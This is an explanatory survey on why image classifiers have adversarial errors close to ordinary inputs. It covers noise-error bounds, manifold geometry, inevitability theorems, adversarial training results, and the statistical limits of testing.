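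Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back within the permitted limit whenever a step exceeds it. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions. In one example, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photo as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

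For clean photos, this agreement is only an observation. Nearly all noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the photo, so the errors could all be that far out. For the noisy copies themselves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to an error. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is less than one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. The median distance equals this maximum when the error set is a half-space. For any classifier that misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies at a σ of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

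Ford and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to estimate this median for five networks, and found that it was already close to the maximum. Such networks can increase their margin around noisy images only by making fewer errors on them. Moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 1 at the same noise level would require the error rate to fall from 1 per cent to about one in 10²³, which no test with random noise could confirm.

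One network for handwritten digits did not fit the pattern. After training on adversarial images, it was better at resisting small, deliberately chosen changes but no more accurate on noisy images, and Ford and colleagues concluded that its decision boundary was not close to flat. The explanation also does not account for why networks make errors in noise. Poor generalisation is part of the reason. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on noisy training photos but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test photos.

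### Directions the training data do not cover

The noise formula does not account for where ordinary photos lie. Of the 3,072 independent directions in which a small photo can change, all but about 20 lead off the data manifold. Training images come from the manifold, so they do little to determine the network's outputs in the directions that lead off it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turned this into a theorem about coverage. To resist every change shorter than ε, a network must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Suppose training guarantees correct answers within a ball of radius ε around each of N training images. If the manifold has k dimensions and k-dimensional volume V inside a space of d dimensions, and ε is small compared with its bends and folds, the balls fill at most this share of the tube:

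[π^(k/2) Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × ε^k N / V

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a fixed number of images, the share shrinks towards zero as the codimension d − k grows. If k is 20 and d is 3,072, the balls fill at most about one part in 10²⁵ of the tube, even when the training set is so large that the parts of the balls lying on the manifold add up to the manifold's whole volume. Because so many directions lead off the manifold, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and a ball reaches that surface only directly above its centre.

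A classifier can still be correct in an uncovered region, depending on how it extrapolates. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a method that is reliable only inside the balls with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. For two classes lying on parallel flat sheets, the nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer examples by a factor of at least 2^(k/2), or about 1,000 when k is 20, because the region it assigns to each training image stretches far out from the sheet. High codimension therefore makes errors possible but not inevitable. Nearest-neighbour classifiers don't easily solve the problem for photos, because they rely on pixel distance, as RBF units do.

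It is also hard to check whether real adversarial examples lie off the manifold, because nobody knows exactly where the manifold is. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no evidence that they do and called for more data. Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two concentric spheres, where the manifold is known exactly, and found errors on it.

### A boundary that clings to the data

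In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that a trained network's decision boundary runs almost parallel to the image manifold and very close to it. Imagine the input space as a box and the manifold as a flat sheet halfway up, with photos of two classes as red and blue patches on the sheet. In their model, the boundary dips just below the red patches and rises just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them as one might expect. Every photo is on the correct side, but a tiny step straight down from a red patch or straight up from a blue one leads to an error.

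In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the short "clinging" phase, each misclassified example pulls the decision boundary towards the image manifold, until the boundary lies close to the manifold everywhere. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the examples push shallow dents into the boundary. The network's scores also become very steep perpendicular to the manifold, because steep scores let shallow dents be enough to classify the examples correctly. This steepness also means that a small change in that direction can cause an error. The model would explain why the changes in an attack usually look like noise, because they point off the manifold rather than towards photos of the other class.

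Shamir's team saw both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a square or on a plane in a cube. They also measured the average distance from test images to the boundary for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. This distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training, because a random boundary in so many dimensions passes close to most images.

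For real images, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (128 for CIFAR-10) and rebuilds it from them. They divided the total length of each attack's change by the length of its component along the manifold, and compared this ratio with the value expected for a random change. They also ran attacks restricted to changes along the manifold.

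| Dataset | Total length ÷ length along manifold, random change | The same ratio for attacks | Length of on-manifold attacks ÷ unrestricted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Attacks on CIFAR-10 restricted to the manifold needed an average change of 1.87, compared with about 0.30 for unrestricted attacks. They altered photos in recognisable ways, such as giving a plane the colours and shape of a bird. Attacks that could move only off the manifold needed changes just 1 to 3 per cent larger than unrestricted attacks did.

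These results fit the general point about codimension, but they don't show the extra preference for perpendicular directions that the dimpled model predicts. A random change is already nearly perpendicular to the manifold because so few directions run along it. The attacks on digits and ImageNet were less perpendicular than random changes, and those on CIFAR-10 were only slightly more so. The last two columns of the table are also nearly the same measurement. If the boundary is flat near the image, an attack confined to the manifold must be longer by exactly the ratio in the third column, whatever the boundary's orientation.

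The estimated manifold is also only approximate. Shamir and colleagues report that the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images were 7.88 away from the originals on average, about 26 times the length of an attack. Another error figure in the same appendix implies a distance of about 0.55, which is still longer than the attack. Directions along the autoencoder's surface may therefore differ from those along the true manifold at the photo.

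### Whether near errors are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that, for some kinds of data, geometry alone causes errors close to correctly classified inputs. Better training cannot remove these errors.

Their main theorem concerns images whose n values all lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole space and larger if it is concentrated. Choose any classifier that gives this class's label to no more than half of the space. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an input with a different label, with a probability of at least

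1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this version, which corrects a misprint in the original statement. The proof starts from the inputs that do not get the class's label, which make up at least half of the space. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that nearly every other input is within ε of them. The remaining inputs have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), so the share of the class that lies among them is at most U times that volume.

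For uniform noise, U is 1, and by the theorem at least 99.3 per cent of images lie within a distance of 1 of a different label or an error. By comparison, two random CIFAR-sized images are about 22.6 apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to a chosen label. By their inequalities, a region of any shape that fills a tenth of the space lies within about 1.9 of at least 95 per cent of all possible images. If class regions are large enough, the closeness to noise that Salvatore and colleagues measured can therefore arise without any special property of neural networks.

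The theorem is much weaker for photos because they are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose a class filled a box covering half the range of each of an image's 3,072 values. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26. That is more than the distance between two images of static, and far more than the distance of about 0.3 at which real attacks succeed.

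Shafahi and colleagues recognised this limit and tested the role of dimension. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the length of the image vector. Doubling the width and height doubles both that length and the Euclidean distance at which errors become unavoidable. Normally trained networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the digits grew. For networks trained on attacked images, the distance needed to fool them doubled each time the width did, in line with the theorem. So the weakness of the normally trained networks came from their training rather than from dimension.

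The data also affect how easily a network is fooled. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photo, and both datasets have ten classes, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool even after training on attacked images. *Discussion and Author Responses*, published in the journal Distill, concludes that no single ingredient of the training procedure can be the whole cause of this vulnerability, because ordinary training on a specially altered set of images can produce a network with some resistance to attack.

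In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal replied to the inevitability theorems by considering classes that have nearly all of their probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who summarise the reply, call such classes localised. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the gaps between CIFAR-10 classes suggest that classes of real photos may be far enough apart.

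Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in photos of seeds, photos of food, and pictures from ten image generators. They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and measured how the box's volume changed with resolution. For seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths shrank from about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to about 0.05 at 96 by 96. The other two datasets showed the same trend. With boxes this small, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a near error falls below zero for changes of the size that real attacks need.

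Part of the shrinkage may come from the method. The largest images had 27,648 values, and some classes had only slightly more samples than that, most of them altered copies of a few hundred originals. Having so few samples relative to the number of values makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. Still, the boxes were already small at the lowest resolution, where there were many more samples than values.

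Attacks got easier as image resolution rose, which suggests that localisation alone does not protect a classifier. The team trained 192 networks, using four designs, either ordinary training or one of three defences, and four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. They recorded the mean squared change per value needed to fool a network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. From the lowest resolution to the highest, that figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell about 6-fold on food photos, 15-fold on seeds and more than 20-fold on generated images.

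The trend reverses when the change is measured as total Euclidean distance. On food photos, the typical change per value fell from 4.5 grey levels to 1.9, but the larger photos had 39 times as many values, so the total distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the larger photos had only repeated the same pixels, the distance could have risen to about 12. The networks therefore lost robustness relative to the size of the image but not in absolute distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks, but their result rules out the inevitability theorem as the explanation for these photos, because the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

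At the highest resolution, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong label had to move the input only 1.5 to 2 times as far, on average, as one who would accept any wrong label.

### How far training widens the margin

Since networks could in principle have wider margins, the obvious remedy is adversarial training, which trains them on the errors near each image. The 2014 version gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on the same image after a fast gradient sign attack. It cut a maxout network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and the network also did slightly better on ordinary digits. Its mean confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent.

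That success was partly only apparent, because multi-step attacks soon defeated networks trained against single-step ones. Madry and colleagues then trained networks against PGD, a multi-step attack. In 2019, Ford and colleagues wrote that, of hundreds of papers on defences, Madry's was the only one they knew of whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Several of the failed defences had only made gradients useless to the attacker, and Ford's team found that these defences did not improve accuracy in random noise either.

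In the experiments on food photos at 400 by 400 pixels, adversarial training multiplied the distance needed to fool a ResNet-50 network on 90 per cent of images by 5.7, but by only 1.5 for a classifier built on CLIP. According to the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dents in the decision boundary without changing its overall shape. Most of the surrounding errors would then remain, but further from the correctly classified images.

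The wider margin also depends on how one measures the change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests of a digit network that Madry's team had trained to resist limited changes to every pixel. Its accuracy fell to 35 per cent when the limit was on Euclidean distance instead, and to zero when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. These drops do not necessarily reflect a fault in the training, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the boundary with the widest margin by one measure can have a very small margin by another. Adversarial training can also make some errors more common. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way was 55 per cent accurate on photos with severely altered contrast, compared with 85 per cent for a normally trained network.

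RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each of the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Benchmark and attack limit | Networks | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost to robust training |
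|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust network on the main CIFAR-10 list classifies 93.6 per cent of test photos correctly without an attack, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary network. Under attack, the robust network's accuracy falls to 75.28 per cent. So for about 18 per cent of the test photos, it gives the right answer but has a margin of less than 8 grey levels, although the gaps between the classes would allow a margin of about 27. The true share may be higher, because a photo counts as robust if AutoAttack finds no error, and only a proof can rule one out.

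## Whether errors also occur among ordinary inputs

Networks misclassify some ordinary test photos, so their errors are not confined to inputs outside the data. But these mistakes might have little to do with the errors that attacks find close to almost every photo. A large enough test on ordinary inputs could reveal the errors that attacks find only if some of those errors are ordinary inputs too.

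Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. An off-manifold adversarial example lies outside the data manifold, like a truck photo with a faint speckle that no camera would produce. An on-manifold adversarial example could occur naturally, like a photo of the same truck from a slightly different angle. For an on-manifold example x̃, made from an input with label y, they require that the network f is wrong and that y is still the most probable true label:

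f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Without the second condition, someone could gradually turn a handwritten 5 into a real 6 and count the network's correct answer, "6", as an error.

A random test has practically no chance of hitting an off-manifold error. It has some chance of hitting an on-manifold error, because the natural inputs right next to a clear error are usually misclassified too, but that chance can be far too small for any test to detect.

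### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consisted of two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, like two concentric rings in two dimensions. A network had to tell from a point's 500 coordinates which sphere the point was on. The correct rule is simply to work out the point's distance from the centre.

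They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. It made no errors. They then searched for errors with PGD, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

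Flat slices through the space show how the test missed these errors. On a random slice, each sphere appears as a circle, and the network's boundary ran between the two circles. On a slice through two directions that the search had found, the network classified the whole outer circle as part of the inner sphere. A single circle is a negligible part of a sphere in 500 dimensions, so 20 million random points could easily miss it and everything near it.

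With the same training procedure, the search found no errors in spaces of 10 to 90 dimensions, although this does not prove that there are none. In 100 dimensions, it did find errors, and the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

### How wrong coefficients give right answers

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares the values in its hidden layer. Its score reduces to

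α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where the z values are the point's coordinates after a rotation. A positive score means "outer sphere". The network is right everywhere only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range. With one million, 325 were outside it, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues used the coefficients to estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. These figures come from the paper's main text, but the caption to a histogram of the coefficients gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, without explaining the difference. In both versions, most of the coefficients are wrong and the network is still almost perfectly accurate.

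This is possible because a random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so its score depends almost entirely on the average coefficient. Suppose the coefficients average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that about half of them fall outside the correct range. For random points on the inner sphere, the weighted sum is then about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. An error requires a sum above 1, which is 10 standard deviations away. But an attacker can choose a point that lies mostly along directions with coefficients above 1, and the network will misclassify it.

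More training did not necessarily help. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. A network can lower its average loss by becoming more confident on typical points while getting a few extremely rare ones wrong.

### From the error rate to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that such errors must be close by, whatever the classifier. If it misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

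Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the formula for errors in noise. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. Among all error sets of a given size, a cap (the piece that a flat cut removes from one end of the sphere) is the furthest from the other points on average. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A cap that covers 1 per cent of the sphere in 500 dimensions reaches down to about 0.10 above the equator, so even its edge is close to most of the points.

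In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million limits it to about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever errors were common enough to count, the measured distance was close to the limit, so moving errors much further away on this dataset requires making far fewer of them.

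We can infer much less about photos from the theorem. The spheres have 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so nearly every direction runs along the manifold. Estimates suggest that small photos lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072. For a sphere with 20 dimensions, the same formula would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about half the radius at a 1 per cent error rate.

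Handwritten digits don't fit the theorem either, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1 per cent of digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. The spheres example proves that a network can pass an enormous test and still misclassify ordinary inputs that lie close to almost every other ordinary input, but it does not show that photo classifiers are like this.

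### Letters and curves made by a known process

By generating images themselves, researchers can use data closer to real images and still know where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They attacked the resulting images by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, then looked for the nearest image that the same letter and font could have produced. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

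As with the tests of the dimpled manifold model, the right angle alone does not show that networks are especially weak in that direction. For a fixed letter and font, only six of the 784 directions run along the manifold, so a randomly chosen direction would also be nearly perpendicular to it.

Stutz and colleagues then searched along the manifold by changing the transformation instead of the pixels. They found errors there too, though these were harder to find. When they trained networks on more images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. So on-manifold errors seem to be the same mistakes that a test set samples, except that an attacker looks for them deliberately. Off-manifold errors are a separate problem, and test accuracy is a poor guide to them.

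Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, pointed out that the spheres and the letters both simplify real data by giving each class its own separate manifold. Real classes can meet, as when a handwritten 7 looks just like a 1. Kindermans and Staats generated 60 by 60 pixel images of curves and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A curve can change gradually from almost touching itself to crossing, and a program can work out the correct label at every stage. They could therefore measure how close each error was to the true boundary between the classes.

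They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, and it classified 98.75 per cent of test images correctly. An attack that changed the pixels by a Euclidean distance of only 0.15 cut its accuracy to 12.86 per cent. They then searched along the manifold instead, by changing the numbers that generate the curve. Accuracy was still 94.8 per cent at the most damaging of the nine step sizes. Confining the search to the manifold removed more than 90 per cent of the adversarial errors.

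The remaining errors were mostly understandable, because they tended to be close to the true boundary, for instance where a tiny loop made the crossing hard to see. Ordinary test errors were even closer, with 53 per cent of them within the smallest distance that Kindermans and Staats measured, compared with 6 per cent of all images. The pixel attack, however, worked on both easy and difficult curves, including those with a large and obvious crossing.

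As a further check, they trained a network on images with added random noise, so that small pixel changes no longer took an image outside its training data. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84 per cent. Noise training was less effective on larger images of curves, with accuracy under attack of 88.52 per cent at 120 by 120 pixels and the same change per pixel. It has helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

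The curves are much more like photos than the spheres are, because 100 points in a plane determine each image, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, while the images have 3,600 pixels. But the network had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet provides, and every label was correct. When it was trained on only about 33,000 different images, its test accuracy was 89.35 per cent. The experiment shows that a network can be nearly free of blatant errors on the manifold and still have them almost everywhere just off it, but not that today's photo classifiers have reached that point.

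### Ordinary changes of viewpoint

A less accurate network makes many more errors on the manifold. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used computer graphics to produce about half a million images of objects in 11 categories. They chose the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the distribution. For images that a network classified correctly, they then searched within the same ranges for a nearby camera setting at which the network misclassified the object.

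For a ResNet18, they found one for 71 per cent of the images, with an average change of 1.83 per cent of the range of the settings. Changing only the lighting worked for 42 per cent. These images had no added noise, and any of them could have appeared in the test set.

But the same network was right on only about 75 per cent of ordinary test images, so a small random test would have shown that such errors were common. Across the seven networks tested, the less accurate ones were generally easier to fool. The camera search succeeded on 85 or 86 per cent of images for three networks with accuracies between 58 and 64 per cent, but on only 45 per cent for the most accurate network, which had an accuracy of 82 per cent. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that on-manifold errors become rarer as test accuracy improves.

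Madan and colleagues also tested networks on points from two separate high-dimensional cubes, an easy task that can be solved using a single coordinate. Networks with more than 99 per cent accuracy still had errors inside the cubes near almost every point, unless the training set was extremely large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed for robustness almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough. Like the spheres, the cubes have data in practically every direction. Both experiments suggest that highly accurate networks still have errors near ordinary inputs mainly when the manifold itself has many dimensions.

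### When the manifold is only an estimate

For real photos, researchers have to estimate the manifold, and their answers depend heavily on how they estimate it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In one method, they used a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and attacked those numbers instead of the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under this attack and under an ordinary pixel attack.

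| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack through the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On generative attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, so the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. But we can't tell from the table which weakness is greater, because the attacks had different limits. The pixel attack could change each value by at most 8 levels, while the generative attack had a limit only on the model's internal numbers. Xiao and colleagues note that the generative attack's images could be far from the originals. Generative models can also produce unnatural images. When Stutz and colleagues used photos of faces, most of their supposedly on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

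Xiao and colleagues' other method limited the length of the change and allowed it only in certain directions. The attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12 per cent when it used the 500 directions in which the images of a class vary most, and to 22 per cent when it used the 500 in which they vary least.

Five hundred directions are far more than the roughly 20 that run along the manifold at any one photo. If the network's boundary is flat and randomly oriented, an attack limited to k of the 3,072 directions must be about √(3072/k) times as long as an unrestricted attack. The factor is 2.5 for 500 directions, 4.9 for 128 and 12.4 for 20. Shamir and colleagues, who estimated the manifold with 128 numbers, found that on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 had to be about six times as long as unrestricted ones. The two studies' results therefore differ partly because the attacker could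 use almost four times as many directions in one study as in the other.

Many of the changes that Xiao and colleagues allowed also take images off the manifold, because adding a broad pattern of light and dark from one photo to another rarely produces a natural photo. Their results show that networks are vulnerable to smooth, photo-like patterns as well as to fine speckle, but not how many of the errors are natural photos.

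*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the manifold inside models that handle both images and text. These models convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The study compared the embeddings of clean and attacked images in CLIP and two similar models, ALBEF and TCL. For a version of CLIP, the attacked embeddings extended further in directions in which clean embeddings vary little. The ten main directions of the clean embeddings also reproduced the attacked embeddings less accurately than the clean ones.

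The difference was often large. Given one clean and one attacked image from a set of captioned photos, a simple measure of distance to the nearest clean embeddings identified the attacked one 99.99 per cent of the time for this version of CLIP. When the attacker also tried to keep that distance small, the figure fell to 67.82 per cent. For ALBEF it fell from 99.75 to 51.38 per cent, little better than guessing. One attack on ALBEF's combined image and text embedding was identified only 54.84 per cent of the time, even when the attacker did not try to keep the distance small.

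Attacks on these models usually leave the region of clean embeddings, but they don't always have to. The attacks were designed to push embeddings away from their original positions, which makes some departure likely. An unusual embedding also does not prove that the image is unnatural, because the model could give an ordinary photo an unusual embedding.

### Why training leaves errors off the manifold

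In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that networks make errors off the manifold partly because training stops too early. Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and is enough to classify most of the animals, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. To get every case right, the classifier must also learn a feature that varies much less, such as whether the animal has a beak.

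Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses one step size for all directions. Features with a large variance make the loss change steeply, so the steps have to be small. Those small steps are then very slow for features with a small variance. For simple linear models, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance features grows with

(σ_on / σ_off)²

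where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations of the two kinds of feature. If wing length varies ten times as much as the other feature, learning the other feature takes about 100 times as many steps. Meanwhile the classifier already gets most examples right and its loss is low, so training appears to have finished. Its boundary still depends too little on the beak and runs close to many of the animals.

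Haldar and colleagues call the low-variance features "off-manifold", even though these features, such as the beak in a bird photo, do appear in the training data. Their theory therefore applies less directly to changes that ordinary photos hardly ever show, such as a faint speckle.

According to the theory, much longer training should widen the margin even without adversarial examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), reports experiments that fit this prediction. Networks trained on handwritten digits and on small images of clothing reached almost zero training loss after about 10 passes through the data, but their accuracy under attack kept rising for up to 1,000 passes. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adapts the step size to each direction. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy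 reached about 80 per cent on digits and 40 per cent on clothing. Madry and colleagues had reported 3.5 per cent for an ordinarily trained digit network.

On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes of ordinary training gave about 60 per cent accuracy under attacks of up to 8 levels per value. That is higher than the 53.4 per cent average of the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, so it needs a demanding check. The reported figures come from PGD, which may miss a nearby error if very long training has made the network so confident that its loss and gradient round to zero. AutoAttack would be a better test because it includes an attack that uses no gradients.

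The gains also disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network during training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation steers training towards a boundary that does not have the widest margin. For the many image classifiers that use it, longer training alone is therefore unlikely to remove the errors close to ordinary photos.

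## What tests and proofs establish about untested inputs

A network can pass a large test and still misclassify inputs close to ordinary ones, so it matters what a test or proof has covered. Coverage can mean the share of all possible inputs, the probability-weighted share of inputs the system will receive in use, or the share of inputs it should handle. For an image classifier, these shares can differ enormously.

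### The share of all possible inputs

Imagine a proof that a CIFAR-10 network is right on all 10,000 test images, and on every image that differs from one of them by at most 8 levels per value. Each photo's neighbourhood holds up to 17³⁰⁷² images, so the proof covers at most

10⁴ × 17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁴ images

That is about one part in 10³⁶¹⁴ of the input space. No current method is close to producing such a proof for an accurate network, and the proof would still leave almost all of the space unchecked.

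Little follows from the figure alone, because people rightly trust many devices after testing a negligible share of their inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ input pairs, about 3 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. But the simplest design is a row of 64 copies of one small part, which adds two bits and a carry from its neighbour. That part has only eight possible inputs, so it can be tested completely. If it handles all eight correctly and the wiring is right, each copy that receives a correct carry produces a correct digit and passes a correct carry to the next, so the circuit adds all 2¹²⁸ pairs correctly.

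Ordinary software has weaker links of this kind between tested and untested inputs. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes two ways to organise test evidence. Testers can sort inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the program should treat alike, or count how often the tests have run each segment of the code. Many runs through a segment without a failure are some evidence that it will work next time.

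Neither approach transfers easily to neural networks. A standard image network performs almost the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test image runs nearly all of the code. The patterns of active ReLU units divide the inputs into groups, each with its own linear formula. But even 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and in a large network two photos will hardly ever share a pattern. The formula for a region also gives only the network's answer there, so a tester still needs to know the correct answer.

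Researchers can rarely read a network's classification rule directly. They could for the simplified network for two spheres, and its coefficients revealed errors that 20 million random tests had missed. For other networks, one way to extend a test result to untested inputs is to use a limit on how fast the scores change. If the correct class leads by 5 at a tested image, and its lead over any other class can shrink by at most 50 per unit of distance, the answer stays the same within a distance of 0.1. Farther from the tested inputs, test results support only statistical conclusions, which depend on new inputs coming from the same source as the test inputs.

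### The share of probability

Suppose a system fails on a fraction q of the inputs from some source. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that source, all of them pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

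If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, all n tests would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that they have treated more than 30 patients.

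Engineers used the same kind of test on the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the system would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. If the system never fails in 5,000 runs, they support that claim at slightly more than 99 per cent confidence.

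Image classifiers seldom pass every test, but the calculation also works with a few failures. The best ordinary networks misclassify about 50 of the 10,000 test photos in CIFAR-10, which gives an upper limit of about 0.63 per cent on their error rate.

The rule depends on conditions that are easy to violate. Bishop and Povyakalo take these conditions from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The tests must be independent and follow the same distribution as real use, and someone must notice every failure. Anyone who repairs the system after a failure must restart the count. By the same logic, a team that tries many networks on one public test set and keeps the best has not tested that network independently.

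### When use differs from testing

The bound survives a limited change in the distribution. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and E the error set. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, then Q(x) ≤ wP(x) for every x. Adding this up over all the errors gives

Q(E) ≤ w P(E) ≤ 3w/n

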